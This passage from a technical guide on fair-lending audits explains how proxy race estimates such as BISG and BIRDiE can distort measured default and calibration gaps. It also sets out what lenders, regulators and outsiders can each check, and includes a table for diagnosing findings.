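The first two methods mix the groups together. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves that assigning each person the most likely race shrinks the estimated gap toward zero within any one area, provided that names are related to the outcome there only through race. In Florida voter records, this method overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while adding up the probabilities understated it by 1.4. The line works better because it uses the difference between neighborhoods. The default rate rises by 3 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 5 points as the probability goes from 0% to 100%.

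But the line is right only if location affects default solely through race. If living in the first neighborhood raised everyone's default rate by one point, the true gap would be 5.6 points and the line would give 6.7. The other methods can also overstate a gap for this reason. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By voters' own reports of race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Random labeling errors would have shrunk the measured gap to $1.71, but assigning each voter the most likely race raised it to $3.42, because the labels and the premiums both depended on location. Default depends less directly on location than these premiums did, so the distortion in a mortgage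 audit may be smaller.

Some auditors assign a race only to people whose estimated probability of belonging to a racial group exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and drop the rest. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) finds that the error in the measured gap was highly sensitive to the threshold on HMDA data when race was inferred from location alone.

### Recent corrections to BISG

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a method called BIRDiE, which lets location affect the outcome directly and uses surnames to separate the racial groups. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place with the same recorded characteristics.

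Surnames can be a misleading guide to race when people change their names at marriage. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied voters in six states with a version of BISG that also uses first names. It correctly identified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Many of the errors involved women who had taken the surname of a husband from another race. Among Black voters, accuracy was slightly higher for women (78%) than for men (76%). For Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their names and lived with a man of another race, using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 11% to 51%.

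If these women default at different rates from other women of their race, even BIRDiE's estimates for the group would be wrong. Dasanaike studied voting rather than loans, so the size of the problem in lending is unknown. An auditor can use earlier surnames where a credit report lists them, or leave out surnames that co-borrowers share.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes the line-fitting method and tests it on 54,248 mortgage applications in Los Angeles. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. Weighting by standard BISG probabilities typically missed this figure by 10.6 percentage points. Fitting a line and adjusting the probabilities for applicants' incomes reduced the typical error to 2.2 points. The adjustment matters because mortgage applicants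 differ from their neighbors. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the applicants. The test favored the method because HMDA data contain no names, and the researchers generated surnames that fit the method's assumptions.

Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, extends the idea to audits that also control for credit characteristics, and calculates how wrong the result could be. If the race probabilities are off by at most δ, the error in the estimated gap is at most

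gap × δ / (2*V*),

where *V* is the variance in the race probabilities that the controls leave unexplained. With a true gap of 3 points, a δ of 0.05 and a *V* of 0.05, the estimate could be off by as much as 1.5 points. The more the controls themselves predict race, the smaller *V* becomes and the less the audit can establish.

Mortgage auditors can check BISG against the race that most applicants report. Among applicants with a 60% estimated chance of being Black, about 60% should have reported that they are Black. If only 45% did, the auditor can recalibrate the probabilities before using them for applicants who reported nothing, though people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. The check should use only self-reported race. According to Inside Mortgage Finance, a CFPB working paper found that race recorded by the lender matches such probabilities more closely than self-reported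 race does, so including it would make BISG look more accurate than it is.

To use any of these methods for calibration, the auditor replaces the default rate with the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted risk. The gap between groups is then the difference in their miscalibration. Where most borrowers reported their race, the auditor should rely first on the reported data and use the estimates as a check.

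### What each auditor can establish

| | Lender | Regulator with confidential HMDA data | Outsider with public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Its own model's predictions | Credit scores and software recommendations | None |
| Race and sex | Mostly self-reported | Mostly self-reported | Mostly self-reported |
| Repayment | Loans it keeps or services | Only by matching to other records | Only by matching, with more loans lost |
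| Refused applicants | Full files | Main financial measures | Some measures, no credit score |
| Best use | Testing its model's calibration by group | Comparing default rates at the same score, and comparing lenders | Finding unexplained gaps in denials and prices |

A lender has the best records but often too few loans. It also can't fully audit software it doesn't own. It can test whether applicants with the same Desktop Underwriter recommendation default at different rates, but only Fannie Mae can check the risk estimates behind the recommendation.

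A regulator can combine many lenders' loans and ask a lender it examines for the model's predictions. FHFA also has a database that tracks a random 5% of mortgages newly reported to Experian, along with the borrowers' credit records, until each loan ends. This sample suits studies of the whole market, but it would include only about 100 of one lender's 2,000 loans to Black borrowers, with three expected defaults.

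An outsider needs more than public data to test calibration. If a lender shares interest rates and repayment records but not its scores, the outsider can compare default rates across racial groups among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, as Coots and colleagues did. The outsider would still have to get borrowers' race from the lender or estimate it.

### What to check after a finding

A calibration gap can have several causes, and the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy.

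| Finding | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| More defaults than predicted in every group | Weaker economy, outdated training data | Compare with other lenders' loans from the same months |
| More defaults than predicted in one group | Missing information, looser exceptions for that group, riskier loan terms | Repeat the test on loans approved without exceptions, with similar terms |
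| Fewer defaults than predicted in one group | Overstated risk, or stricter selection by underwriters | Compare approval rates at the same predicted risk |
| Ratio near 1 but slope below 1 | Noisier credit files | Compare AUC and length of credit history by group |
| Higher ECE in a small group | Chance, or a real error | Recalculate for the larger group in samples of the same size |
| No significant error in a small group | Good calibration, or too few loans | Report the confidence interval and add more years |
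| Error with BISG but not with self-reported race | Mistakes in BISG linked to location | Recalibrate the race probabilities and test again |
| Same predicted risk but different approval rates | Manual decisions, extra lender rules, facts outside the model | Read a sample of the approved and refused files |
| Same predicted risk but different prices | Discretionary discounts, different products or dates | Compare the same product on the same day |
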